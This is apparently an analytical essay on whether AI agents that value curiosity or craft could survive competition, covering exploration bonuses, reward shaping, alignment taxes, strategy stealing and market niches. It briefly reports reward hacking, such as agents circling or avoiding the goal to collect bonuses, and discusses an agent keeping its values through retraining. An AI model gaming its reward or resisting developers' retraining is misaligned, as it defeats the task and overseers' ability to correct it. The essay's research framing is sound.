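In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied agents that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. They compared the designer's own reward with rewards chosen to compensate for this limit. Suppose food is eight steps away and the agent looks three steps ahead. Every direction looks equally bad to it, so it wanders. A reward for visiting places it has not seen recently keeps it moving into new territory until the food comes within range. An agent that looks eight steps ahead sees the food and doesn't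 need the extra reward. In the experiments, the added reward likewise helped shallow planners, but its advantage disappeared once an agent could plan deeply enough.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used simulated evolution to produce controllers for a robot in a maze with misleading dead ends. One method kept the controllers that finished closest to the exit. The other, novelty search, kept those that finished somewhere earlier robots had not, regardless of how close that was to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, the first method reached the exit in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. The first method kept choosing robots stuck in a dead end near the exit, because any robot on the correct route had to move away from the exit first.

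Novelty search did well partly because the maze walls left robots few places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze, and novelty search solved it in only about one run in twenty. The search rewarded novelty, but the winning robots were not themselves curious, because each ran a fixed controller. A developer could likewise use novelty search to find a good agent that has no curiosity, and then sell that agent.

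### Curiosity bonuses in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason. The model attempts a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. The model can learn only from solutions it tries, and it tends to settle early on a few ways of answering. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to make models explore more during this training. Some reward uncertainty and others reward unusual solutions. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a bonus based on the model's internal activity.

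Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters and gave it a bonus for answers to which it had assigned a low probability. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that a wrong answer could never earn a positive reward. Without the bonus, the model averaged 48.2 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks. It reached 50.6 when they gave a strong bonus early in training and then removed it abruptly. Fading the bonus out gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7, depending on the schedule. Keeping the bonus until the end gave 48.2, the same as no bonus.

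The bonus also made the model's accuracy on one benchmark rise more slowly at first than under ordinary training, though it later caught up and moved ahead. A developer who stopped early would have seen only the slowdown. These results fit the example of the test, where a bonus corrects a poor estimate but hurts once the estimate is good. However, they come from a single model size, and a gain of 2.4 points is small.

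Keeping a novelty bonus can also damage abilities that the training reward does not measure. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found that adding one directly to a standard training method made answers more varied, but slightly lowered mathematical performance and made the model worse on tests of general knowledge. They point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full reward in mathematics, so the reward does not correct such damage.

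Their solution was to split the work between two models. An explorer receives a bonus for unusual solutions, but only when the answer is correct, because otherwise it could earn reward for novel nonsense. The researchers keep the shortest sound solution to each problem, up to 500 in a round, and train a separate student on them. The student then practises with a reward for correctness alone. In a single round, the explorer trained for 200 steps and the student for 100. Across three models of between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the student did better than a model given standard training for the same time. One round even beat standard training with four times as many steps.

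This is good evidence that exploration can improve a model, but it also makes it seem less likely that exploration will produce path-valuing agents. The developer keeps the explorer's discoveries, discards the explorer and releases a student that was never rewarded for novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum present this as a benefit because they can push the explorer much harder than a model they mean to deploy. The student might still pick up some of the explorer's habits from its solutions, but a correctness reward gives it no incentive to keep any that waste effort.

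A bonus may also help less when a model's behaviour is already varied. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs. One version earned a small bonus for finding a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had found. The version without the bonus became able to solve five new problems and lost the ability to solve one, a larger net gain than the version with the bonus. Before this training, the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for a bonus to add. The two versions received different amounts of computing power, so the comparison is only suggestive.

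Punjwani and Goldblum's results, compared with the gains that Dai and colleagues found, look like an early sign that more capable models need curiosity bonuses less. Dai and colleagues started with a raw model that averaged 9.2 per cent on their benchmarks. Two of Punjwani and Goldblum's three models had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, and a direct bonus did not help. But the experiments also used different bonuses and schedules, and Dai and colleagues got no gain either when they left their bonus on.

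These bonuses may also have little to do with curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that a bonus like the one in *CDE* measures how unusual the model's own output is, without regard to how the world will respond. By their definition, a curious agent predicts what its actions will do, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned after the conversation ends. They cite a few experimental systems that come close, including one that revises written hypotheses about its surroundings as it acts.

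They also propose a test in which the experimenter offers the agent actions that are about equally useful for its task, sees whether it prefers the more informative one, and then switches off the curiosity signal to see whether the preference goes away. This would detect a working drive. To find out whether the agent values learning for its own sake, the experimenter would also have to make the information useless for every later task and tell the agent so. An agent that only calculated the value of information would then stop giving anything up for it, while one that values the path itself would continue.

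### Bonuses that do not change the best policy

If a bonus never fades, training can settle on behaviour that earns the bonus instead of doing the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer bonuses that shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had already found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem even if it never fades.

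They were responding to failures such as that of a simulated cyclist that other researchers had rewarded for riding towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned a bonus whenever it moved closer and paid nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives a bonus of

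γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. Take γ as 1 for simplicity, and suppose that the start has a potential of 0, a halfway point 3 and a place near the goal 7. Riding forward earns 3 and then 4. Riding back to the start costs 7, so a full circle earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over the agent's whole lifetime. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. In a task that goes on indefinitely, with γ below 1, only the starting potential remains. The agent's actions don't affect that potential, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. The bonus can still speed up learning by rewarding progress long before the agent reaches the goal.

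Lidayan and colleagues extended the method to potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, which lets a designer reward gathering information. In one experiment, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers it had tried, the agent tried more levers than it would have without help, found the rewarding one, and settled on it. Another agent, given a bonus for varying its recent pulls, kept leaving the good lever to pull useless ones because the bonus was larger than the reward it gave up. It behaved like a path-valuing agent whose inefficiency never went away.

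The guarantee covers the best policy, but does not ensure that an agent will find it faster. Lidayan and colleagues also trained an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires backing up one slope to gain speed for the other. A plain bonus for being far from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the exit so it could keep collecting the bonus. Turning the same measure into a standard potential stopped this but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the farthest distance the agent had reached so far sped up learning, and the agent still learned to leave the valley.

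A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of curiosity without building an agent that gives up results for it. Developers who want a path-valuing agent would have to choose a bonus that does not cancel and accept the loss. That loss may grow with ability, since Lidayan and colleagues expect more powerful learning algorithms to be better at finding ways to collect a bonus at the expense of the real task. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an AI for getting better at compressing what it sees. Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, hoped that this would lead the AI to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could get far more reward by building devices that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key.

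### Whether competition produces such drives

Humans are playful and curious even though their ancestors faced competition for millions of years, and other mammals have these drives too. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes play and curiosity as simple ways of making a learner explore. He argues that if harsh competition could produce creatures like us, there must be something wrong with a theory in which it destroys everything except the pursuit of fitness. He also rejects the idea that values need a break from competition to develop. In his view, organisms free from selection mostly drift, and rarely into anything we would value.

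Millidge's account depends on agents having limited computing power. He argues this for cooperation, where rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out in each case whether theft would benefit them. An agent that could do the full calculation every time would not need the rule, and he doubts that such an agent would have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. The same reasoning applies to curiosity. A drive to investigate saves an animal from calculating the value of each piece of information, and becomes less useful as that calculation gets easier. Millidge largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, but they differ over whether competing AIs will have enough computing power to do the calculation.

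A commenter under the talk thinks this overstates how capable an AI must be to give up a drive. He says people follow thousands of rules of thumb without thinking, and drop them as soon as they stop working. As a child he asked his parents for lifts, and he stopped when he grew up. He argues that an AI could treat curiosity the same way without superhuman powers, because working out when to investigate is no harder than working out quantum mechanics. He thinks things people care about for their own sake, such as friendship, are much harder to give up than these habits. Millidge replied that competition can produce things we would call good, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so. He also accepted that cooperation among AIs might not lead to the kind of values he had described.

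Millidge therefore needs a reason why a useful habit would become a lasting value. The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* offers one, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land. An AI that wants only paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and to resist changes to its motives that would make it more effective. A rival that wants intelligence for its own sake has neither burden. Over a long competition, the essay argues, aims that began as means become ends, above all the aim of becoming more intelligent.

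The essay concedes that an agent can study and gather resources without valuing either for its own sake. Its case therefore depends on whether keeping a separate final goal is a large enough handicap to matter in competition, and it doesn't estimate how large that handicap is. It says what evidence would count against it, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence in complex environments. A commenter doubts that intelligence always wins, since ants do very well, and software that needs few resources and copies itself quickly might too.

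Even if the essay is right, most path-valuing agents would still be at a disadvantage. Selection would favour an agent that wanted to become more capable by the quickest route over one that valued the effort of working things out. The first agent would copy the published scheduling method and spend the saved day learning something new.

Treating a means as an end can also greatly reduce an agent's performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where a reward function mixes a little of the value of a useful step into the value of the final goal. An agent trained on that reward performs badly when measured by the true one. They chose the example to show what makes an environment sensitive to this mistake, so it is not evidence that the loss is usually so large. But it is a reason to doubt that a slight preference for a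 useful activity always reduces performance only slightly.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

Both sides agree that a drive to learn can help a limited agent and that a perfect calculator would not need one. They disagree about where real AI agents will fall between these extremes. An experiment could settle much of this disagreement by measuring whether the gain from a curiosity bonus shrinks as models improve.

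Researchers would train models of increasing ability, each with and without a bonus, using equal computing power. They would tune the bonus separately for each model, because one that suits a weak model may be too large for a strong one. They would also need tasks on which every model scores well below the maximum, because a model near the maximum has little room to improve. Sorg, Singh and Lewis ran a small version of this experiment when they varied planning depth. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Punjwani and Goldblum tested a model with more than about 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results what happens at larger sizes.

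The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as the ability of the models. If the gain from a drive to learn falls towards zero on problems of fixed difficulty but persists when problems get harder as models improve, agents will need the drive for as long as people give them work at the limit of their ability. If the gain disappears in both cases, capable agents no longer need the drive, and keeping it is an inefficiency like any other.

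The researchers should also separately measure the effect of keeping the curiosity bonus after the agent has learned the job. If the bonus helps only during training, developers have a reason to use it there and remove it before release. Selection would favour agents that go on valuing learning only if the bonus kept improving their performance at work.

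## Alignment taxes, and whether the cost of such values can be postponed

If a taste for learning or craft does lower an agent's output, somebody has to bear the loss. AI researchers found a similar loss, called the alignment tax, when they made systems safer and some became worse at other things. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a short reference entry, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system. If alignment takes away all of a system's performance, developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

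Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense, and delay before release. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, incurred all three. Leike roughly guesses that it cost 5 to 20 per cent of what OpenAI had spent on developing GPT-3, the model underneath. The work took about nine months the first time, and OpenAI later cut that to three by reusing data and code. The first version also did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in restored most of the lost performance.

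For most customers, though, alignment training improved performance. People who compared answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which was hard to use because nobody had trained it to help.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts proposals for safe AI in nearly the same way, by performance, cost and date. It rates training a leading AI system to have human values as very competitive on performance but poor on date, because getting the values right would probably take longer than other approaches.

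Leike prefers to measure lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 per cent. He puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but three extra answers on a tenth of the tasks add only 30 per cent. By this measure, the scheduling agent's process cost of 10 per cent is a tax of about 11 per cent, if output rises in proportion to computing power.

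### A side effect of training

Most research on the alignment tax has dealt with unintended damage to models' general abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the tax to Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. The usual measure is a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes out as a formula.

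Safety training can make a model much worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes two models that became less safe as they learned to reason at length. Training them to refuse harmful requests made them safer again, but lowered their accuracy on reasoning tests by about 15 percentage points. One of the two may have lost less accuracy when trained on a second set of safety examples, which came from a related model, but its safety also improved less.

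Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the loss, such as freezing the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* adjusts each training step so that, to a first approximation, it leaves general ability unchanged. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) picks training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a slight loss remained after such repairs, and it includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. This seems the better reading because the size of the loss has varied so much with the data and the method.

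The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* describes Christiano's two approaches to the tax, which are paying it and reducing it. Paying it means persuading developers to accept the loss, or arranging for all of them to accept it together. Reducing it means making algorithms easier to align, or favouring those that already are, but this approach mostly fails for a path-valuing agent.

### A cost that comes from the values themselves

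In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of alignment tax. The first arises if it is hard to give an AI whatever values its developers choose, perhaps because good outcomes are harder to measure than clicks. The research on reasoning models has been reducing this tax. The second comes from the content of the values. An AI that will not lie is at a disadvantage wherever lying works, even if its developers instilled honesty perfectly and at no expense.

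Process cost is of this second kind. Suppose a developer wants a scheduling agent that puts a weight of 20 on working out its own method, and training produces that weight. In the earlier example, such an agent gives up 10 units of output in every 100. A better training method cannot recover that output, because the agent is already doing what the developer asked for. But if training went wrong and left the agent with a weight of 5, it would copy the published method and lose no output. Developers who want path-valuing agents may therefore see process cost rise as their training methods improve.

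A path-valuing agent could produce less than its rival both because it chooses less efficient methods and because training it to love effort might have damaged its mathematical ability. A developer could separate the two effects by making the agent use the published method and comparing its output with the rival's. Suppose the rival produces 100 units and the agent produces 90 when it can choose its method. If the agent produces 100 with the published method, its ability is intact and its preference explains the whole gap. If it produces only 95, training damage explains the remaining 5-unit gap, and better training could repair that damage.

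Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch to another model. He is much less worried about the tax on work that isn't for sale. If using AI for alignment research on a new system would take 1 per cent of that system's development budget, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to only 11 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a laboratory could afford a very wasteful agent for a small job that it had to do anyway, but it would have no reason to prefer one.

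### Copying the strategy and keeping the values

An agent might avoid the competitive disadvantage of its values by behaving like its rivals for as long as competition lasts. The idea goes back to a proof about certain two-player games in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and win with the same strategy. The players cannot both win, so no such strategy exists.

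Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this idea to competition between people and AI systems with other aims. Roughly, he supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the far future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could also do. If people begin with 99 per cent of the resources, they should end with about 99 per cent of the influence, and can decide afterwards what to use it for. A utilitarian competing with an AI built to make paperclips would build the same factories and fight the same battles as the AI, and they would act differently only once they began to use what they had won.

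The proof does not extend to Christiano's broader use of the idea. He drew support from Jessica Taylor's theorems about coalitions in games where the players divide a fixed total, but these hold only for special games, or for coalitions of a certain size that know the other players' strategies. He listed eleven ways the assumption might fail, and his aim was to make it closer to true. Some of his readers think it is so far from true that this effort is wasted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the essay with him at length, pointed out that people cannot copy a strategy they do not understand.

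Dai's objection does not apply to an agent that is as able as its rival. The scheduling agent understands the published method. But if it insists on working things out for itself, it will not want to copy what a rival does.

### Spreading first and enjoying later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, gave the most favourable case for waiting. He imagined two civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. The Locusts seem certain to win, since they use no resources on happiness.

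Shulman thinks the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would spread at almost exactly the same speed. The quickest way to spread is to send probes that build more probes wherever they land. Such a probe already has to carry an enormous amount of data about navigation and engineering, and an instruction to start producing happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that data. Most of the probe's mass is engine, fuel and machinery, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the delays from stray meteorites.

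Even that difference would matter if the race went on forever, but it ends because space is expanding and galaxies beyond a few billion light years are already out of reach. The Eudaimonians can then turn to what they care about with nearly half of everything. A commenter accepted that the argument holds for settlers with enough foresight and self-control to wait that long. Another reply was that building patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

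Carlsmith's distinction between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about helps describe what the Eudaimonians have done. When parents hire a guard for their children, they buy the guard's labour, their own love directs it, and the children are what they value. The guard doesn't need to love anyone. Similarly, an agent that enjoys solving hard problems could work in a plain, efficient way, or have another system do so, and then spend part of the proceeds on hard problems.

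A simple example shows why an agent gains by waiting to spend resources on process. An outcome-driven agent starts with 1 unit of resources, reinvests everything, and doubles its holdings ten times, to 1,024. A second agent spends a fifth of its output on process throughout. It grows four-fifths as fast, so in the same time it doubles its holdings eight times, to 256. A third agent behaves exactly like the first until the competition ends, then spends a fifth of its holdings on process.

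| Agent | Held at the end of the race | Spent on process in total | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-driven | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Values process in all its work | 256 | about 64, along the way | 256 |
| Postpones | 1,024 | about 205, at the end | 819 |

The agent that waits ends up with more than three times as much of the activity it loves as the agent that could not wait, and more than three times the resources. Resources set aside for one doubling period support twice as much of the activity at the end of it. Even an agent that cares only about the activity should therefore prefer to wait, unless it is so impatient that it values an hour of the activity one period from now at no more than half an hour of it today.

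### Which agents can wait

The third agent values some difficult activity but does not mind when it does the activity or on what problem. Bostrom's hobbyists, who do their own sums for pleasure, could be like this. Suits's traveller Jones is, because he can take the ordinary road to C on weekdays and race Robinson on Sunday.

The second agent cannot postpone acting on its taste, because that taste concerns how it does the work on which it competes. A cabinetmaker who thinks furniture ought to be made by hand gets no satisfaction from running a factory for thirty years in order to retire to a workshop, because he thinks every chair from the factory was made wrongly. If the scheduling agent feels the same about schedules, no amount of later study makes up for a schedule it copied today.

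An intermediate agent might care about the proportion of its lifetime's work that it does the hard way, and would accept some shortcuts early if enough work remained. Because resources grow by doubling, the early work would be a small part of the total, so this agent could postpone the hard work nearly as well as the hobbyist. A value that prohibits ever taking the shortcut rules out waiting altogether.

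Carlsmith lists prohibitions among the ways strategy stealing can fail, and gives moral examples such as refusing to lie, cheat or steal. The scrupulous side's frequent wins in stories are not evidence that it would win in reality. A ban on copying published methods is stranger than a ban on theft, but it probably applies far more often in ordinary work.

People who hope for AI agents that care about how they do things seem mostly to want that care to show in the work. While an agent postpones acting on its preferences about process, it gives its customers nothing different from what an outcome-driven agent would, and nobody could tell from its behaviour which of the two it was.

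### Whether the time for enjoyment comes

Shulman's settlers can stop expanding when they reach the last galaxy, but a firm has no comparable endpoint. If both agents in the example kept growing after the first ten doublings, and the patient one then began to spend a fifth of its output on process, it would manage eight more doublings while its rival managed ten. Its share of their joint resources would fall from a half to a fifth, the same share the impatient agent had after the first round. Waiting would have delayed the decline in the earlier growth-gap calculation but not prevented it. Postponement works only if growth ends or the agent's savings are safe from richer rivals.

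A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent at work today owns nothing. If it saves a day by copying the published schedule, that day belongs to the delivery company. The agent would be rewarded only if the company promised it computing time later and kept the promise, and if the agent were still running by then. Developers replace their models often, so a patient agent could easily be retired before it did any of the things it had postponed.

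An agent that postpones taking inefficient routes also has to keep its taste for them while it waits. Shulman points out that computers can compare spare copies of a file and correct errors, which makes accidental change far rarer than in living things. That protects an instruction stored in a file, but a neural network's tastes are spread through the same weights as its skills, and retraining alters both. An agent that is rewarded for speed for years, and that helps design more capable successors, could lose its taste without any copying errors.

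Guarding against this takes resources. Suppose the agent passes through ten redesigns, one for each doubling, and each carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the taste. It then has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its values through all ten. If it could cut the risk to 1 per cent per redesign by spending 2 per cent of its output on checking its successors, that chance would rise to 90 per cent, but it would finish with 891 units while a rival that skips the checks would have 1,024. The checks are worth it to the agent, since 90 per cent of 891 is well above 60 per cent of 1,024, but they still put it at a disadvantage against an agent that would accept any powerful successor. Carlsmith includes this among the failures he lists, noting that some values may win partly because their holders do not mind if they change.

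Competition can also act directly on an agent's taste for inefficient routes. Carlsmith, too, thinks competition may keep nudging agents towards wanting power or growth for their own sake. An agent that postpones its enjoyment for a long time is exposed to this pressure and may never return to what it postponed, as sometimes happens to people who plan to make money for ten years and then paint.

### Rivals that want only growth

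The extreme case is an agent that wants only to grow. Carlsmith borrows the word "locust" for it, though he came to regret using an insult that prejudges the question. An agent that wants paperclips must at some point stop growing and make them, so it has some reason to save material. A growth-only agent has no such reason, and would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that hopes to use the galaxy later will not do that, so it cannot copy everything its rival does, however patient it is.

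Bargaining can help when every party loses by racing, but it does not help with an agent that values only growth. Two countries that build up huge arsenals against each other would both be better off with small ones, and two civilisations that burn fuel to reach the same stars first would both prefer to go slower. In such cases, a treaty that all parties could trust would leave each of them with more. Carlsmith expects better technology to make such treaties easier, and thinks Alexander's essay on multipolar traps conflates these races with the harder case. A growth-only agent does not regard the burning as waste, so it would refuse the treaty because it would lose what it wants.

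Most of a path-valuing agent's troubles lie somewhere in between. Two path-valuing agents that are each cutting back on craft to undersell the other are in Alexander's trap, and both would gain from an agreement to stop. An ordinary outcome-driven competitor is not in the trap, because it loses nothing by being efficient. It would agree to slow down only if somebody paid it, and that payment would add to the cost of the path-valuing agent's preferences. A growth-only agent would not agree to slow down even for payment, though it might agree to a border if fighting would slow its growth.

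Carlsmith admits that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because he chose the rival to suit the argument. For any given agent, some possible set of values is bound to beat it, but nobody may ever build an agent with those values. This is a fair point in favour of path-valuing agents against growth-only rivals, but it doesn't help them against outcome-driven agents, which developers are building now.

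### Whether defence is easier than attack

A stronger reply is that being smaller matters little to an agent that can keep what it has. A commenter under Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that conflict in space would favour the defender at roughly 80 per cent, and concludes that leaving growth-only agents unchecked would lose only about a fifth of the future's expected value. He argues that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could hold a place with a small part of its resources unless an attacker used far more.

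How much protection this gives depends on how many units of attack each unit of defence stops. Suppose the rival from the example attacks with all 1,024 of its units. If each unit of defence stops 5 units of attack, holding the rival off takes 205 units, which is a quarter of what the patient agent has left and four-fifths of what the other path-valuing agent has. If each unit stops 50, it takes about 20 units, or 2.5 per cent of what the patient agent has left and 8 per cent of what the other has. At that ratio, even the agent that never postponed anything could carry on as it liked.

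A small advantage in speed would also matter less. A rival that spread 1 per cent faster for a fixed time would reach a volume of space about 3 per cent larger, but could not use the extra space to ruin the other. Shulman adds that the case for burning resources weakens as the reachable universe fills up, since there is less left to reach.

Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that space favours the defender. The commenter himself gives reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures may be easy targets, so a defender who wanted safety would have to do without them. He also thinks there is around a 40 per cent chance that somebody could set off vacuum decay, a physical collapse that would destroy everything it reached. An agent with very few resources might be able to start the collapse, and no local defence would stop it.

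The reply covers only possessions, but a business also depends on its customers. Defence that takes few resources would protect an agent's savings, machines and stars. It would not stop customers from leaving for a faster rival, because they can leave without attacking anything.

### Testing whether an agent can wait

To find out whether an agent is a hobbyist or a cabinetmaker, developers could train it to value working methods out, using one of the bonuses that do not cancel, and then give it a long run of jobs with published solutions. Any computing time it saved would go into an account that grew by, say, a tenth after every job, and the agent could use the balance on problems of its own whenever it liked. A hobbyist that trusted the arrangement would copy the solutions, let the account grow and use the time near the end, while a cabinetmaker would keep working the methods out and leave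 the account nearly empty. An agent that doubted it would ever get the time would behave much like a cabinetmaker, so the developers would first have to show it, over several shorter runs, that it could use the time it saved.

The more informative part would come halfway through, when the developers would retrain the agent for speed alone, as a company under pressure would, then check whether it still spent its savings on hard problems when the time came. They would repeat this with stronger retraining and with successors that the agent had helped to design. If the agent's taste for hard problems usually survived, protecting it would take few resources, and Shulman's argument would apply to agents of this kind as well as to probes. If the taste usually disappeared, an agent that postponed its hobbies would probably lose them.

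## The case that such agents could survive in niches or under protection

An agent whose tastes lower its output, and which cannot postpone satisfying them, might still survive if it does work that its rivals don't take from it, or if somebody protects it from them. A *niche* is a part of a market or environment where a design competes successfully although it would lose elsewhere.

Niches can appear even where there seems to be no room for them. Millidge points out that the ocean contains an enormous variety of plankton, even though they live on sunlight in much the same environment everywhere and face extreme competition for resources. If harsh competition left only the fittest design, one super-plankton should have displaced all the others long ago.

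Millidge gives several reasons. An organism can't spend the same energy on two abilities, so species specialise. Improving any one ability tends to bring diminishing gains. Each species also creates openings for others by existing. When one species becomes very common, others gain by adapting to counter it, and species with unrelated strategies do better too. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, which in this case means that a design does better when it is rare than when it is common. Millidge compares it to people banding together against somebody who is about to take over.

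Something similar could happen among AI agents. If every haulage firm runs the same outcome-driven agent with the same published method, their vans will queue at the same depots at the same hour. Suppose such an agent produces 100 when few others use the method, and queues reduce that output steadily as the method spreads, by up to 20 when everyone uses it. A path-valuing agent that works out its own routes avoids the queues and always produces 90. Outcome-driven agents produce more than 90 and spread while they have less than half the market. Above half, they produce less than 90 and path-valuing agents spread instead, so the market settles at an even split. But if queues reduce output by at most 8, outcome-driven agents still produce 92 when they have the whole market, and path-valuing agents disappear. Path-valuing agents produce 10 less than an uncrowded rival, so they survive only if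 crowding eventually lowers their rivals' output by more than that.

This protects an unusual method, but not necessarily an agent that likes finding one. An outcome-driven agent can also notice the queues and work out its own routes as soon as that improves its results. It would then produce 90 as well, so the path-valuing agent would have lost its handicap without gaining an advantage.

In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, writing about the paradox of the plankton, suggested that many species coexist because conditions in the water change before any one species can eliminate the others. AI markets also change quickly, but change helps a design only if it sometimes favours that design. If path-valuing agents always produce a little less, a changing market affects only how fast they lose ground.

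Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values. Their variety is good evidence that competition can support many ways of surviving at once. But each of those ways brings in at least as many resources as it uses, and plankton are no evidence that an activity that doesn't would survive competition.

Specialisation would not help an agent that is worse at everything, because the owner of a computer chip can run either kind of agent on it and has no reason to pick the one that produces less. Trade between countries is different. A poor country can sell whatever it is least bad at because a rich country cannot take over its workers and make them as productive as its own.

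### Preferences that pay because others can see them

An odd preference can also benefit its holder by changing how other people behave. The economist Robert Frank (1987) made this argument about human feelings in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. He points out that a blush is embarrassing when it reveals a lie, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in deals that require trust. Such deals require people to commit to something they will later want to get out of. In his model, people end up with tastes that help them keep these commitments, and that are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

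*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) reviews the book in which Frank developed the idea. Guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when punishment isn't worth the trouble. Both look irrational at the time, but others prefer to trade with people who would feel guilty and are less likely to cheat people who would get angry.

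A taste for thorough work could help an AI agent in the same way. Suppose a client pays 100 to have software tested and cannot tell afterwards how carefully the agent looked. Testing properly costs the agent's owner 30, and a quick look costs 10. An agent built to earn as much as possible takes the quick look and nets its owner 90, while one that likes to test properly nets 70. The careless agents therefore spread if clients cannot tell which kind they are hiring. But clients who can tell hire only the thorough agent, and the careless one has to take ordinary work that nets, say, 50.

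Frank also showed how honest people and cheats could coexist, again through frequency-dependent selection. In the example, suppose that a quick look costs the client 200 on average in missed faults, and that it costs 10 to check beforehand whether an agent is careless. Clients will check only if more than 5 per cent of agents are careless. Careless agents keep 90 and multiply while nobody checks, but once they pass that level every client checks, so they keep 50 and become less common. The market settles at about 5 per cent careless agents, or at 0.5 per cent if checking costs only 1.

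Collins doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank's argument requires, because many psychopaths appear trustworthy. If cheats fail mainly because people find them out later, reputation keeps people honest, and an agent without feelings about honesty can protect its reputation by calculation. Millidge lists memory, repeated dealings and roughly equal power among the conditions for cooperative values to evolve. A taste for thoroughness should therefore be worth most in one-off jobs whose quality nobody can check later.

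An agent's preference for a way of working has value in the market only if the client benefits from it. An agent that tests its work thoroughly is path-valuing if it gives up earnings to do so even when no one would know. The client pays for that preference because it makes the result more reliable, but would have no reason to pay for a preference for reinventing published methods.

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved much more generally that, in almost every game of the kind they studied and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of distortion raises the player's true payoff, as measured by the undistorted aims. So under any process in which players with higher payoffs spread, a population will not end up consisting only of players who pursue their true payoff.

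The proof compares two effects of a small bias. If a player is already doing the best it can, a small bias barely lowers its payoff, and halving the bias cuts the loss to about a quarter. But rivals who can see the bias react to it, which changes the player's payoff roughly in proportion to the bias. If the bias is small enough and in the right direction, the player gains more from their reaction than it loses from the bias itself.

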